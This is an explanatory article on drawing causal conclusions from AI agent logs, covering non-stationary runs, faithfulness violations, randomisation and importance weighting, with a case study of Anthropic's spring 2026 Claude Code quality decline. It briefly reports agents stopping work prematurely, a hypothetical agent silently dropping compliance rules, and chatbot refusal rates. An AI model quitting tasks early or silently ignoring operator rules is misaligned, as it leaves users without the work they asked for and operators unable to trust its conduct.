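Time-series methods such as PCMCI assume that each step depends on earlier steps in the same way throughout the run, which *Causal Discovery in Semi-Stationary Time Series* (2024) calls causal stationarity. A transcript rarely meets this assumption because the agent's context changes during the run, even if the model doesn't. At step 5, the context contains the instructions and a few tool results. By step 95, it may contain dozens of failed attempts, with a summary in place of the early messages. *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* (Anand, 2026) describes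 a hypothetical agent that checks company records for several days. Its compliance rules drop out of its context and stop influencing what it does, but it carries on without any error message.

Pooling the steps of such a run can create the same false association as pooling two versions. An agent might use the summariser in 20% of early steps and 80% of late ones, and make mistakes in 10% of early steps and 30% of late ones, whether or not it uses the summariser. If there are equal numbers of early and late steps, the pooled mistake rate is again 26% with the summariser and 14% without it.

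Time-series methods also look for causes at fixed delays. In an agent's run, the first instruction is 4 steps back at step 5 and 94 steps back at step 95. If it affects both steps, the same influence appears at two delays, and a method limited to the last few steps would miss the longer one.

Methods for changing time series do not solve the problem, because each assumes a particular kind of change. According to *SpaceTime*, Regime-PCMCI requires states that recur, and another extension of PCMCI requires causal effects that follow a repeating cycle. Many agent runs go from a nearly empty context to a full one only once. CD-NOD assumes smooth change over time, which does not fit the abrupt change when software replaces 50 messages with a summary. The context vector in CDC-MAS is meant to allow for changing mechanisms, but the algorithm has to infer those mechanisms from the same run.

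The direction of influence can also change. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a car: the engine drives the wheels when the car is going uphill, and the wheels drive the engine when it is going downhill. A graph of the whole journey needs arrows in both directions between the engine and the wheels. Similarly, tool errors may lengthen an agent's context early in a run, and the long context may cause more errors later.

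When many runs of one workflow are available, a better approach is to treat each run as one row and compare equivalent moments. For example, the analyst could compare the last step before the software summarises the history with the first step afterwards. Step numbers are a poor way to match these moments across runs, because one run may reach the summary at step 30 and another at step 70. The log therefore has to record when the software shortened the history and what it removed.

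### How Anthropic traced the decline of Claude Code

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 involved changes both between runs and within them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, identifies three causes:

| Change | Dates | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent |
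| Caching change that repeatedly deleted old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
| New limits on message length in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic had announced the first change in a dialog box, though some users missed it. InfoQ quotes a complaint that the company had changed the system prompt without telling users.

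The caching change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it repeat the deletion on every later turn. A session therefore worked normally until its first long break, after which the model increasingly lost track of why it had chosen its current approach. A saved conversation could still contain reasoning that the model no longer received.

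Before Anthropic published its findings, users tried to explain the decline from their own logs. The most detailed analysis, which Claude wrote from the user's data, covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. InfoQ credits it to Stella Laurenzo, and benvanik (2026) posted a copy as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. The agent read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 over the next two weeks.

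The analysis linked the decline to a feature that hid the model's reasoning and reached all sessions between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the feature only removed the reasoning from the screen and from stored transcripts. The analysis itself contains evidence for this, because the reasoning had become shorter before the feature arrived. It estimated the length of hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block, and the median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 560 in the first days of March. The median was 600 once all reasoning was hidden.

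The three changes that Anthropic identified don't explain the whole decline either. The ratio of reads to edits had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. Cherny mentioned an earlier change, on 9 February, that let the model decide how long to reason. But even before that, the ratio had dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks in the logs, so the type of work may have mattered too.

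By early March, several possible causes overlapped. The default effort fell, the reasoning disappeared from the logs, and the user went from running one to three sessions at once to ten or more. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The user also responded to the failures by adding a script that caught the agent when it tried to stop work too early. As evidence of decline, the analysis cites 173 such catches after 8 March and none before. But according to the same analysis, the script was unnecessary in the good period, so there may be no earlier catches only because the script did not yet exist.

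Anthropic had the source code and could rerun the product, but its staff also struggled at first. Their own use and evaluations did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, made the caching bug hard to reproduce, even when staff tested the public version. Staff needed more than a week to find and confirm its cause. Anthropic says it could identify the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

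The company found the harmful prompt instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of evaluations. It had released the instruction on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so users who switched models that day received both changes. Tests on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 separated the effects of the two changes by showing that the instruction lowered each model's score by 3%.

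## Causes that leave no correlation behind

Hidden common causes and changing systems can make unrelated things look causally connected. Conversely, a real cause of failure may show no correlation with it, and a causal discovery method will then leave that cause out of the graph.

Causal faithfulness is the assumption that rules out causes that leave no correlation behind. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, define it as the converse of the causal Markov condition. It says that any two variables X and Y are dependent given any set Z of other variables, possibly empty, unless the Markov condition, applied to the true graph, implies that they are independent given Z. Three invented agents show how this assumption can fail.

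### An error that a checker hides

Suppose a research agent sometimes retrieves the wrong document. The error usually triggers a checker, a second model that reviews the whole answer before the agent sends it. The checker also finds mistakes that have nothing to do with the document, so a reviewed answer is safer than an ordinary one. In 10,000 typical runs, the numbers are:

| | Runs | Failures | Failure rate |
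|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval error | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |
| Error, checker triggered | 1,600 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Error, checker not triggered | 400 | 160 | 40% |

Of the 2,000 runs with an error, 200 failed. This 10% failure rate is the same as in runs without an error, so errors and failures are independent. Errors still cause failures, since the 400 unnoticed errors led to about 120 more failures than 400 ordinary runs would have had, but the 1,600 reviews prevented about 120. Effects can also cancel in a linear model where X affects Y directly with strength a and through a third variable with strengths b and c. The total effect is a + bc, which is zero if a = −bc.

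The PC algorithm would find errors and failures independent without conditioning on anything, and delete the line between them. It would keep the lines connecting reviews to errors and to failures, since reviews follow errors and reviewed runs fail less often than the rest (2.5% against 11.4%). Because errors and failures were independent without conditioning on the review, PC would treat the review as their common effect and draw error → review ← failure, a graph in which failure causes the review.

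Timestamps would show that something is wrong, but more runs would not, because the false graph matches every independence in the data. Zhang and Spirtes call this an undetectable violation. Their example is birth control pills, which raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises the risk. If the two effects balanced exactly and the data covered only pills, pregnancy and thrombosis, PC would output a graph in which thrombosis causes pregnancy.

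PC correctly finds that retrieval errors have no total effect on the failure rate while the checker works. The rate would stay at 10% whether the operator forced an error in every run or prevented them all. But PC's graph also wrongly implies that removing the checker would make no difference. Without the checker, 40% of runs with an error would fail, and the overall failure rate would rise from 10% to 16%.

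An error can also cause a particular failure even if its average effect is zero. Of the 160 runs that failed after an unnoticed error, only about 40 would have failed without it.

### Causes that act only together, and causes that never vary

Suppose two agents write parts of the same spreadsheet. Each picks one of two date formats at random, and the run fails exactly when the formats differ. Half the runs fail whichever format the first agent picks, and the same is true for the second agent. The two choices are also independent of each other. PC therefore removes all three lines in its first round of tests and finds no cause for the failures, even though the two choices together determine whether a run fails.

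Zhang and Spirtes describe a similar case with two coins and a bell that rings more often when the coins differ. They point out that no causal graph is faithful to such data, so an analyst could in principle notice the problem. In the spreadsheet logs, the agents' choices are unrelated overall but always differ among failed runs. PC never makes that comparison because it has no lines left to test. A column for whether the formats match would reveal the cause immediately, but someone has to think of adding it. (How to divide the blame between the two agents is a separate problem.)

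The example depends on an even split. If the second agent chose the day-first format 60% of the time, runs would fail 40% of the time when the first agent chose that format and 60% when it chose the other. The first agent's choice would then correlate with failure.

A cause that never varies leaves no correlation. If every logged run used the same system prompt, the prompt cannot correlate with anything, even if one sentence in it caused every failure. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) includes constant variables among its examples of unfaithfulness.

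### Tool results that depend only on the input

Suppose an agent uses a tool to look up prices by product code. The tool always returns the same price for the same code, and for one discontinued product that price is wrong. A wrong price raises the failure rate from 10% to 40%. The true causal graph is code → price → failure.

The code determines the price, so price and failure are independent given the code. Code and failure are also independent given the price, because the code affects failure only through the price. PC therefore deletes both lines to failure, even though code and price each correlate with it. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) works through the same pattern and concludes that PC is unsound when one variable determines another.

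Many parts of an agent always return the same output for the same input, including calculators, caches and most scaffolding code. A language model nearly does too if the operator turns off random sampling. An analyst who knows that the product code determines the price can merge the two into one variable, which restores the correlation with failure. But the logs still can't show whether the wrong price or something else about that product caused the failure. To find out, someone would have to give the agent the right price for the same product code.

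### Whether exact cancellation is likely

The standard defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. In the checker example, errors and failures are independent only if

0.8 × (failure rate after a review) + 0.2 × (failure rate after an unnoticed error) = failure rate without an error.

With the other numbers unchanged, the correlation disappears only if the failure rate after a review is exactly 2.5%. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, the parameter values that produce such exact cancellations have zero volume among all possible values. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved the same for discrete variables. In both cases, parameters drawn from a smooth probability distribution therefore have zero probability of producing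 an unfaithful system. Boeken and colleagues showed, without restricting distributions to particular families, that every unfaithful system has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it, and that a small enough change to a faithful system leaves it faithful.

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, objects that real systems are not random draws. Rational numbers also have zero probability in a random draw from the number line, yet people use them often. Evolution favours mechanisms that cancel disturbances. Some sea slugs live in estuaries where the tides change the water's salt content, and two kinds of ion pump keep the salt balance inside their muscle cells steady. Over a wide range, the salt inside is then independent of the salt outside, even though the salt outside affects it in several ways. Slugs with less well-matched mechanisms were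 less likely to survive.

Operators regulate their agents in a similar way. They may add checks until retrieval errors no longer raise the failure rate, then stop because more checks cost money. Their goal would then be for the checks to cancel the errors' effect on the failure rate exactly or almost exactly.

Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, replies that such a balance has a cause of its own, which belongs in the graph. In one of his examples, a city improves its roads and hires just enough police to offset the extra deaths from speeding. The city's decision depends on how dangerous speeding is, so this danger affects both the number of police and the number of deaths. A graph with only roads, speeding and deaths leaves out this common cause. If the graph includes the decision, faithfulness fails only if the effects cancel for every decision the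 city might have made.

This suggests pooling logs from earlier and current versions of the agent as a practical check. If an earlier version of the checker caught only half of all retrieval errors, 21.25% of runs with a retrieval error would have failed in that period, against 10% of the others. The pooled logs would then show the correlation. The check doesn't work if the operator tuned the agent before the logs began.

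In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (2023), Weinberger accepts that self-regulating systems widely violate faithfulness, and says that earlier models, including his own, left out the regulating feedback. But he considers these violations harmless if the model describes the system at the right time scale. Suppose a coding agent reruns its tests and corrects its program until they all pass. A typo at step 3 affects step 4 but not the finished program, so a causal graph of whole runs can correctly omit the typo, but a graph of individual steps must include it. This is less reassuring for someone investigating a failure, because regulation has often broken down in failed runs.

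### Near-cancellation and the number of runs

Meek concluded that the interesting problem for learning from data is near violations of faithfulness, which have nonzero probability. If the checker catches 70% of retrieval errors instead of 80%, then 13.75% of runs with a retrieval error fail, compared with 10% of runs without one. Faithfulness holds, but the correlation between error and failure is only about 0.05.

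The number of runs needed to detect a correlation r, with a test at the 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, is roughly

n ≈ ((1.96 + 0.84) / r)²

For r = 0.05, this is about 3,100 runs. Halving the correlation quadruples the number. With 500 runs, the test would miss a correlation of 0.05 about four times in five, and PC would delete the line as it would if the cancellation were exact.

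*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2003) therefore studies a stricter assumption, strong faithfulness. It requires every correlation, including correlations given other variables, to be larger in magnitude than some threshold λ unless the graph implies that it is zero. The smallest λ that PC can work with shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so it is about 0.01 for 10,000 runs.

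Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, simulated linear systems to estimate how often this assumption fails. Each system had 10 variables, each linked to two others on average, and the strength of every arrow was drawn at random between −1 and 1. Nearly all the systems violated strong faithfulness at λ = 0.1, about 90% did at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. One reason is that a single correlation that is too small can be enough to violate the assumption, and each system has 11,520 correlations. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and an analyst can test each pair given any of 256 sets of the other variables.

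PC does not run every possible test, but the proportions fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted just the tests most relevant to which lines it draws. Making every arrow strong helped when the graph had few loops (ignoring the arrows' directions). It hardly helped when many paths connected the same variables, because strong effects can also cancel each other. Agents that keep their whole history in context are closer to the graphs with many paths, although their parameters were not chosen at random.

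An analyst who doesn't know the system cannot say how many runs are enough to remove the risk. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) recounts a 2003 proof by Robins and colleagues that no method can recover the equivalence class of graphs with uniform consistency under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions alone. For any one faithful system, PC's chance of error goes to zero as the logs grow. But for any number of runs, some faithful system is so close to an unfaithful one that PC is still likely to be wrong.

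### Methods that assume less

Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2006), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, split the faithfulness assumption into two parts, which PC uses in different steps. Adjacency-faithfulness, which PC needs to find the lines, means that two variables with an arrow between them are dependent given any set of the others. Orientation-faithfulness, which PC needs to find the directions, concerns three variables in a row whose ends have no arrow between them. If adjacency-faithfulness holds, it is possible to check from the data whether orientation-faithfulness fails.

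Suppose an outage makes an agent use a backup search tool instead of the main one. The agent gives up without searching in 5% of runs, whether or not there is an outage. It fails in 10% of runs with either tool and 60% of runs without a search. The true graph is outage → tool → failure, where "tool" can be main, backup or none, but the failure rate is 12.5% with or without an outage. The PC algorithm therefore finds that outages and failures are independent when it doesn't condition on the tool, and wrongly concludes that failures influence the choice of tool.

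Conservative PC also tests whether outages and failures are independent given the tool, and they are. The algorithm treats the middle variable as a common effect if it belongs to none of the sets that make the outer two independent, and rules this out if it belongs to all of them. Here the tool belongs to one set but not the other, so the algorithm marks the three variables as ambiguous. In simulations, Ramsey and colleagues found that conservative PC ran almost as fast as PC and drew significantly fewer false arrowheads, even when faithfulness held.

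This caution is less useful for agent logs, where timestamps usually show the direction of causation. Conservative PC still assumes adjacency-faithfulness, which all three of the earlier examples violate. Zhang and Spirtes proved that other violations are detectable under an even weaker assumption, triangle-faithfulness, which rules out cancellation only among three variables that all have arrows between them. The date-format and price-tool examples satisfy this assumption, but the checker example does not. According to *A Review on Algorithms for Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2016), the Very Conservative SGS algorithm uses Zhang and Spirtes's result. In *Weakening faithfulness* (2016), Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer modified conservative PC to make it more robust under triangle-faithfulness.

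Timestamps allow a simpler method. Uhler and colleagues note that if the order of three variables is known, faithfulness problems do not arise, because the analyst can test each possible cause while holding the other earlier variables constant. For example, among runs without a review, 40% of those with a retrieval error fail, compared with 10% of those without one, so the analyst keeps the arrow from error to failure.

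| Example | PC and conservative PC | Testing each earlier variable given the others |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Miss the effect of errors and reverse the effect of reviews | Finds both causes |
| Date formats | Find no cause of failure | Finds both causes |
| Price tool | Find no cause of failure | Finds no cause of failure |

The method still needs a great many runs to hold a long series of earlier steps constant, and it assumes there are no hidden common causes. If hard tasks trigger more reviews and also fail more often, comparing only unreviewed runs can distort the link between errors and failures.

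Knowing the order of the variables can help even without testing everything that came before. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) gives an example in which two causally linked variables look independent only when the analyst holds a later variable constant. The paper's algorithm identifies the later variable as downstream and leaves it out of the test, so it still finds the right causal graph.

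### How well agents recover from errors

Finding out how far errors and recoveries cancel in agents requires experiments. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on household tasks in a text-based simulator. They sometimes replaced what the agent saw with an observation from two actions earlier. They then continued each run from the same point with and without a "refresh", in which the software looks at the environment again and shows the agent the result.

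| 106 tasks, immediate refresh | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Net change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Observation out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

When observations were outdated, refreshing changed the outcome of 27 tasks, for a net gain of only seven. The 95% interval for the average effect ran from −2.8 to 16.0 points, so it could have been zero. If an operator refreshed at random and 64% of the logged observations were correct, the average effects of refreshing outdated and correct observations would cancel exactly. Refreshing would then show no correlation with success, although it changed the outcome of about one run in seven. Recording whether each observation was outdated would reveal the two opposite effects. Their sizes are uncertain, and in a separate set of 100 tasks the net changes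 were 0 and +4 points.

The experiment also shows how a transcript can mislead readers about why a run recovered. In another set of tasks, refreshing rescued ten runs with outdated observations. Eight of those runs still succeeded when the researchers performed the same refresh but hid the result from the agent, so most of the recoveries did not depend on the new information, which a reader of the logs would naturally credit.

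Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to refresh the agent's observations only when it predicted a benefit. On 75 new tasks, the agent succeeded 81.3% of the time with correct observations and 60.0% with observations two actions out of date. Selective refreshing raised the success rate with outdated observations to 69.3% and left the rate with correct ones unchanged. This reversed less than half of the drop, so outdated observations would still correlate with failure in the logs.

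That result comes from one small model and one kind of repair. Stronger agents may recover more often, which would make their errors harder to link to failures statistically.

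## When logs alone are enough

A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems because chance decides which cases receive the treatment. Deployed agents already involve a lot of chance, because a language model draws each action at random according to its probability, and operators split traffic between prompts, versions and servers. If the log records enough about these random choices, an analyst can estimate causal effects without running the agent again.

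### A small experiment at every step

Suppose the refund agent has just received a list of two orders, and the model has a 90% chance of opening the headphone order and a 10% chance of opening the laptop order. The random numbers that settle the choice are unrelated to the difficulty of the task or to later events. If many runs reached exactly this context, those in which the agent opened the laptop order would differ from the others only by chance up to that point, so any systematic difference in how they ended would be an effect of the choice.

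He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, prove this in general:

E[outcome | do(action), context] = E[outcome | action, context]

The left side is the average outcome if someone forced the action in that context, and the right side is the average outcome in the logs. Task difficulty doesn't need to be recorded, because it affects the model's choice only through the context, which is the same in all the runs compared. The proof assumes that the log determines the whole context, that the sampling noise is independent of the task and its environment, and that a tool's result depends only on the action and the environment.

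Statisticians call this condition sequential ignorability. The epidemiologist James Robins developed the method behind it in 1986 for mortality studies in which exposure continues over time. A doctor who adjusts a treatment at every visit produces similar data, but the analyst then has to argue that the records include everything the doctor acted on. He and colleagues point out that with agents, an operator can log everything the model received but may not find runs in which the agent acted differently in the same context.

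Runs that made different choices in the same context are easiest to find at the first step, because all runs of a task start from the same context. *Capable but Unreliable* examined 515 model-task pairs, each with three runs, of which some succeeded and some failed. In 308 of these runs, the agent started with a different tool than it did in most runs of that task. Of those 308, 51.3% succeeded, compared with about 49% of all runs in the 515 pairs. An unusual first tool therefore made no detectable difference on average, although it may have helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

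The paper has weaker support for its main claim, that keeping to the set of tools used by most successful runs of a task helps an agent succeed. Successful runs did keep closer to that set, but an agent chooses each tool in response to what has already happened in the run. The difference between successful and failed runs also became statistically clear only three-quarters of the way through. An agent that is already failing may try unusual tools, so using them could be a result of failure rather than a cause.

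### What breaks the experiment

The argument fails if the model received an input that the log omits. Suppose a research agent's memory contains a wrong answer to the customer's question. This makes the agent less likely to search the web and more likely to fail. If the log omits the memory, skipping the search appears to cause failures that came from the wrong answer.

Unlogged summaries of earlier messages cause the same problem. He and colleagues stress that reweighting the log cannot solve it, because the log contains no trace of the missing factor. They suggest an experiment instead. The operator's software decides when to shorten the history, so it could do so at random.

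Unlogged reasoning is a problem for the analyst if it stays in the context, because a plan that the model writes at step 3 may influence both its action at step 3 and its mistakes at step 8. If the software discards the reasoning as soon as the agent acts, the reasoning can affect the outcome only through that action, and the analyst can treat it as part of the random draw that produced the action.

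The model must also work the same way in all the runs being compared. The 2025 Claude routing error violated this condition, because an affected session could have the same logged context as an unaffected one.

Long runs rarely share an identical context, so analysts usually compare runs with similar contexts. This reintroduces confounding when the description of the context omits something the model reacted to. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) used this approach on public chatbot logs from 15 language models to estimate whether refusals make users leave. The estimate was possible because the same model sometimes refuses a request and answers an almost identical one. Kireyev described each request by a risk score and 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning.

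Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal. Adjusting for the request reduced the difference to 3 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the original difference arose because people who send risky requests tend to leave anyway. For the first version of GPT-4, a difference of 17 points remained after adjustment.

The 1,024 numbers may not capture wording typical of jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. The model may react to that wording, and the people who use it may be unusually persistent. Kireyev therefore calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each result. Thirteen combinations of model and data source had enough data, and in 6 of them the hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal.

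### Weighting runs by the probability of the action

Analysts don't need matching contexts if the log records how likely each action was. In the earlier example, searching the web makes the research agent less likely to fail. The log doesn't record which tasks were hard, but suppose it records the probability that the model would search, which was 80% on hard tasks and 20% on easy ones. The analyst counts each run as 1/p runs, where p is the probability of the choice the agent made.

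| Agent's choice | Probability of that choice | Runs | Failures | Weight | Weighted runs | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 80% | 400 | 240 | 1.25 | 500 | 300 |
| Search | 20% | 100 | 8 | 5 | 500 | 40 |
| No search | 20% | 100 | 70 | 5 | 500 | 350 |
| No search | 80% | 400 | 40 | 1.25 | 500 | 50 |

The weighted failure rates are 34% with a search and 40% without one. They correctly show that searching reduces failures, whereas the raw rates made it look harmful. The analyst can calculate the weighted rates without knowing which tasks were hard.

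The same idea can estimate how often an agent would fail under a different policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ × Πₜ [π_new(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) / π_log(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)]

Here n is the number of runs, and Yᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. The action at step t of run i is aᵢₜ, and hᵢₜ is its context. For each step, the formula divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the logged policy, then multiplies these ratios over the run. Runs that are more likely under the new policy than under the logged one therefore get more weight. This method, importance weighting, works only if the logged policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

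Getting the probabilities right is difficult. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, note that some providers, including OpenAI and Google, offer models that can return the probability of each piece of text. But a model can express one action in many ways. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the exact probability of an action is the sum of the probabilities of every text that the software would translate into it, and that these texts are impossible to list. The paper's likelihood-based comparison methods approximate the sum with the probability of one standard wording. Reasoning adds another complication, because once a model has written that it will search, the probability of the search call is close to 100%, however unlikely that plan was at the start of the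 step.

Analysts can also estimate the probabilities afterwards. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this from features of each conversation turn. Its estimated probabilities for the choice of tool differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points on average. The paper does not claim that its estimates are unbiased for long conversations.

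If the model is still available, it is better to send it the saved context several more times and count how often it makes each choice. Athey and colleagues propose this for chatbot replies. This requires slightly more than the logs, but it doesn't require restoring the environment or repeating the rest of the run. They also recommend that operators log one reply the system could have given but did not, along with its probability relative to the reply it gave. They call each interaction logged this way a "micro experiment".

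### How quickly the usable runs disappear

Statisticians call it overlap when each action being compared had some chance of occurring. Suppose a new policy always takes one particular action in each context, and the logged agent takes that action half the time. Over ten steps, only one run in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout. That run counts as 1,024 runs and the others count as zero, so a log of 10,000 runs contains about ten usable ones.

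Smaller changes also compound, so a probability ratio of 1.2 at each step grows to about 237 over 30 steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after further training. The original model gave many of the trained model's actions about the same probability as its own actions, so the paper also compared the probabilities of whole runs to measure how far training had shifted behaviour.

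A question about one step requires far less data. For example, if we ask what would have happened had the agent searched at step 3 and then continued as usual, the ratios for all the other steps are 1. If the agent had a 50% chance of searching at step 3, about half the runs would be usable.

Treating each logged decision separately can give a wrong estimate of how a new policy would perform. In *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues (2017) logged a load balancer, a program that distributes requests among servers, while it chose between two servers at random. Weighting each request separately, they estimated that sending every request to the faster server would give an average response time of 0.31 seconds. The actual average was 0.70 seconds, because the extra requests overloaded the server. An agent's actions similarly change the contexts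 it meets later.

At some steps there is no overlap. If an agent makes the same mistake every time it meets a certain context, its logs don't show what would have happened if it had acted differently. He and colleagues examined ten points in three runs of a coding agent and had it choose again four to six times at each. At five of them, it made the same choice every time. In Kireyev's data, Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky requests, often so predictably that its logs could not give a precise estimate.

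Operators can create overlap deliberately. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes a controller that can randomly choose the type of action a model takes at each step. Sequential ignorability then holds by design rather than by assumption.

### Experiments that deployment creates

Operators often test several versions of a prompt or model at once. If they assign versions at random, keep each user or conversation on the same version, and log the assignment, comparing the groups shows the effect of the version. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tested variants of a software agent this way, assigning one to each conversation and keeping it if the user came back.

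*Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomly assigned visitors on 100 shopping sites to groups between May and September 2026. Some visitors met one of two sales agents that used different models but had the same system prompt and tools, so comparing those two groups isolates the effect of the model. Beforehand, the study ran an A/A test, which divided visitors into groups without giving any of them an agent. These groups should not differ, so a difference can reveal faults in the assignment or logging. The test passed on 98 of the 100 sites.

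Assigning prompts at random can also show the effect of an action that the agent chooses for itself. In the earlier research agent example, the agent searched in 40% of runs and failed in 36.4% with the first prompt, and searched in 60% and failed in 35.2% with the second. If the prompts affect failure only by changing how often the agent searches, 20 extra searches per 100 runs prevented 1.2 failures. Each extra search therefore lowered the chance of failure by 6 percentage points on average, which is the true effect. Athey and colleagues describe a change to a system prompt as this kind of instrumental variable. The calculation fails if the second prompt also changes something else, such as how carefully the agent checks its answers.

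Logs are less useful when users choose the model themselves. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) considers users whose unrecorded circumstances affect both which model they pick and how satisfied they are. In its analysis, a randomised sample and simulated model outputs identify the model's effect on satisfaction, and the ordinary logs only make the estimate more precise.

Staged rollouts give some users a new version before others. Change.org, a petition website, introduced an AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared how petitions changed in the first three countries with how they changed in Australia over the same weeks. This comparison isolates the effect of access to the tool only if petitions in all four countries would have followed parallel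 trends without it. Operators can avoid that assumption by choosing the first users at random, but if a release combines several changes, they can still measure only the combined effect.

If a provider's load balancer assigns sessions to servers at random and the log records which server ran each session, a higher failure rate on one server suggests that something about that server contributes to the failures. Lecuyer and colleagues note that routing by a fixed formula also counts as random if its inputs are unrelated to the circumstances that affect the outcome. Routing by customer would not count if some customers sent harder tasks.

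Outages take a service away from everyone at once, so users don't select themselves into the affected group. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that this makes a sudden loss of access more informative than gradual adoption. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compared 5,868 outages and other incidents at 30 AI and related providers in 2025 and 2026 with public records of automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On days with an eight-hour disruption, the number of traders releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level, while programs already in use traded as before. This suggests that traders use AI to write the programs but not to run them.

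Investigators can use an outage to identify an effect only if nothing else that affects the outcome happens at the same time. Researchers studying ChatGPT outages and share trading checked news reports for other services that failed at the same times, according to Singapore Management University. The cause of the outage must also be unrelated to the outcome. The refusals by the shop's overloaded database don't meet this condition, because a sale makes both refusals and confusing orders more common.

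### What group rates say about one failure

These methods estimate average effects, but an investigator may want to know what caused a particular failure. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that a failure would not have happened without the suspected cause, given that both occurred.

In the earlier example of randomly refused database calls, this probability could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Tian and Pearl's general formula, with p₁ for the failure rate with the suspected cause and p₀ for the rate without it, is:

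max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Suppose an operator shows an agent a document in randomly chosen runs, and the agent fails in 50% of runs with the document and 20% without it. The formula gives a range of 60% to 100%, so at least 60% of the failures with the document would not have happened without it. The probability is exactly 60% only if the document never prevents a failure. Courts have often accepted that an exposure probably caused a disease if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this inference is valid when there is no confounding, because the probability of necessity must then exceed 50%. A smaller increase in risk does not prove that the exposure probably wasn't the cause, since the upper limit may still be 100%.

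Further details about the runs can narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, shows. Suppose half the questions are long and half are short:

| | Failures with document | Failures without document | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions | 90% | 20% | 78% to 89% |
| Short questions | 10% | 20% | 0% to 100% |
| All questions | 50% | 20% | 70% to 90% |

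The last row combines the limits for the two groups. It also shows that the 60% figure would be wrong here, because the document prevents some failures on short questions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges using the parts of the causal graph that the analyst knows.

Ordinary logs can add information to an experiment. Suppose that before the experiment, the agent decided for itself when to open the document. In 100 typical runs, it opened the document in 40, and 28 of those failed. It did not open the document in the other 60, and 18 of those failed. The experiment shows that 20 of the 100 runs would fail if the agent never opened the document. Those 20 include the 18 that failed without it, so only 2 of the 40 runs in which the agent opened the document would have failed anyway. The document was therefore necessary for at least 26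 of the 28 failures in those runs, or 93%. Neither the experiment nor the logs could establish this alone, and the calculation requires the same agent and the same mix of tasks in both.

### When a log-only claim is warranted

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends that developers state the assumptions behind a causal estimate and calculate how far violations could change it. For a claim based only on an agent's logs, the analyst should be able to show that:

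1. Chance decided whether the suspected cause occurred, or the log contains everything that could have influenced both the cause and the outcome.
2. Each alternative had a real chance of occurring in the contexts under study, and enough runs contain each one to measure the difference.
3. The log includes successes as well as failures, and any runs left out were left out at random or at a known rate.
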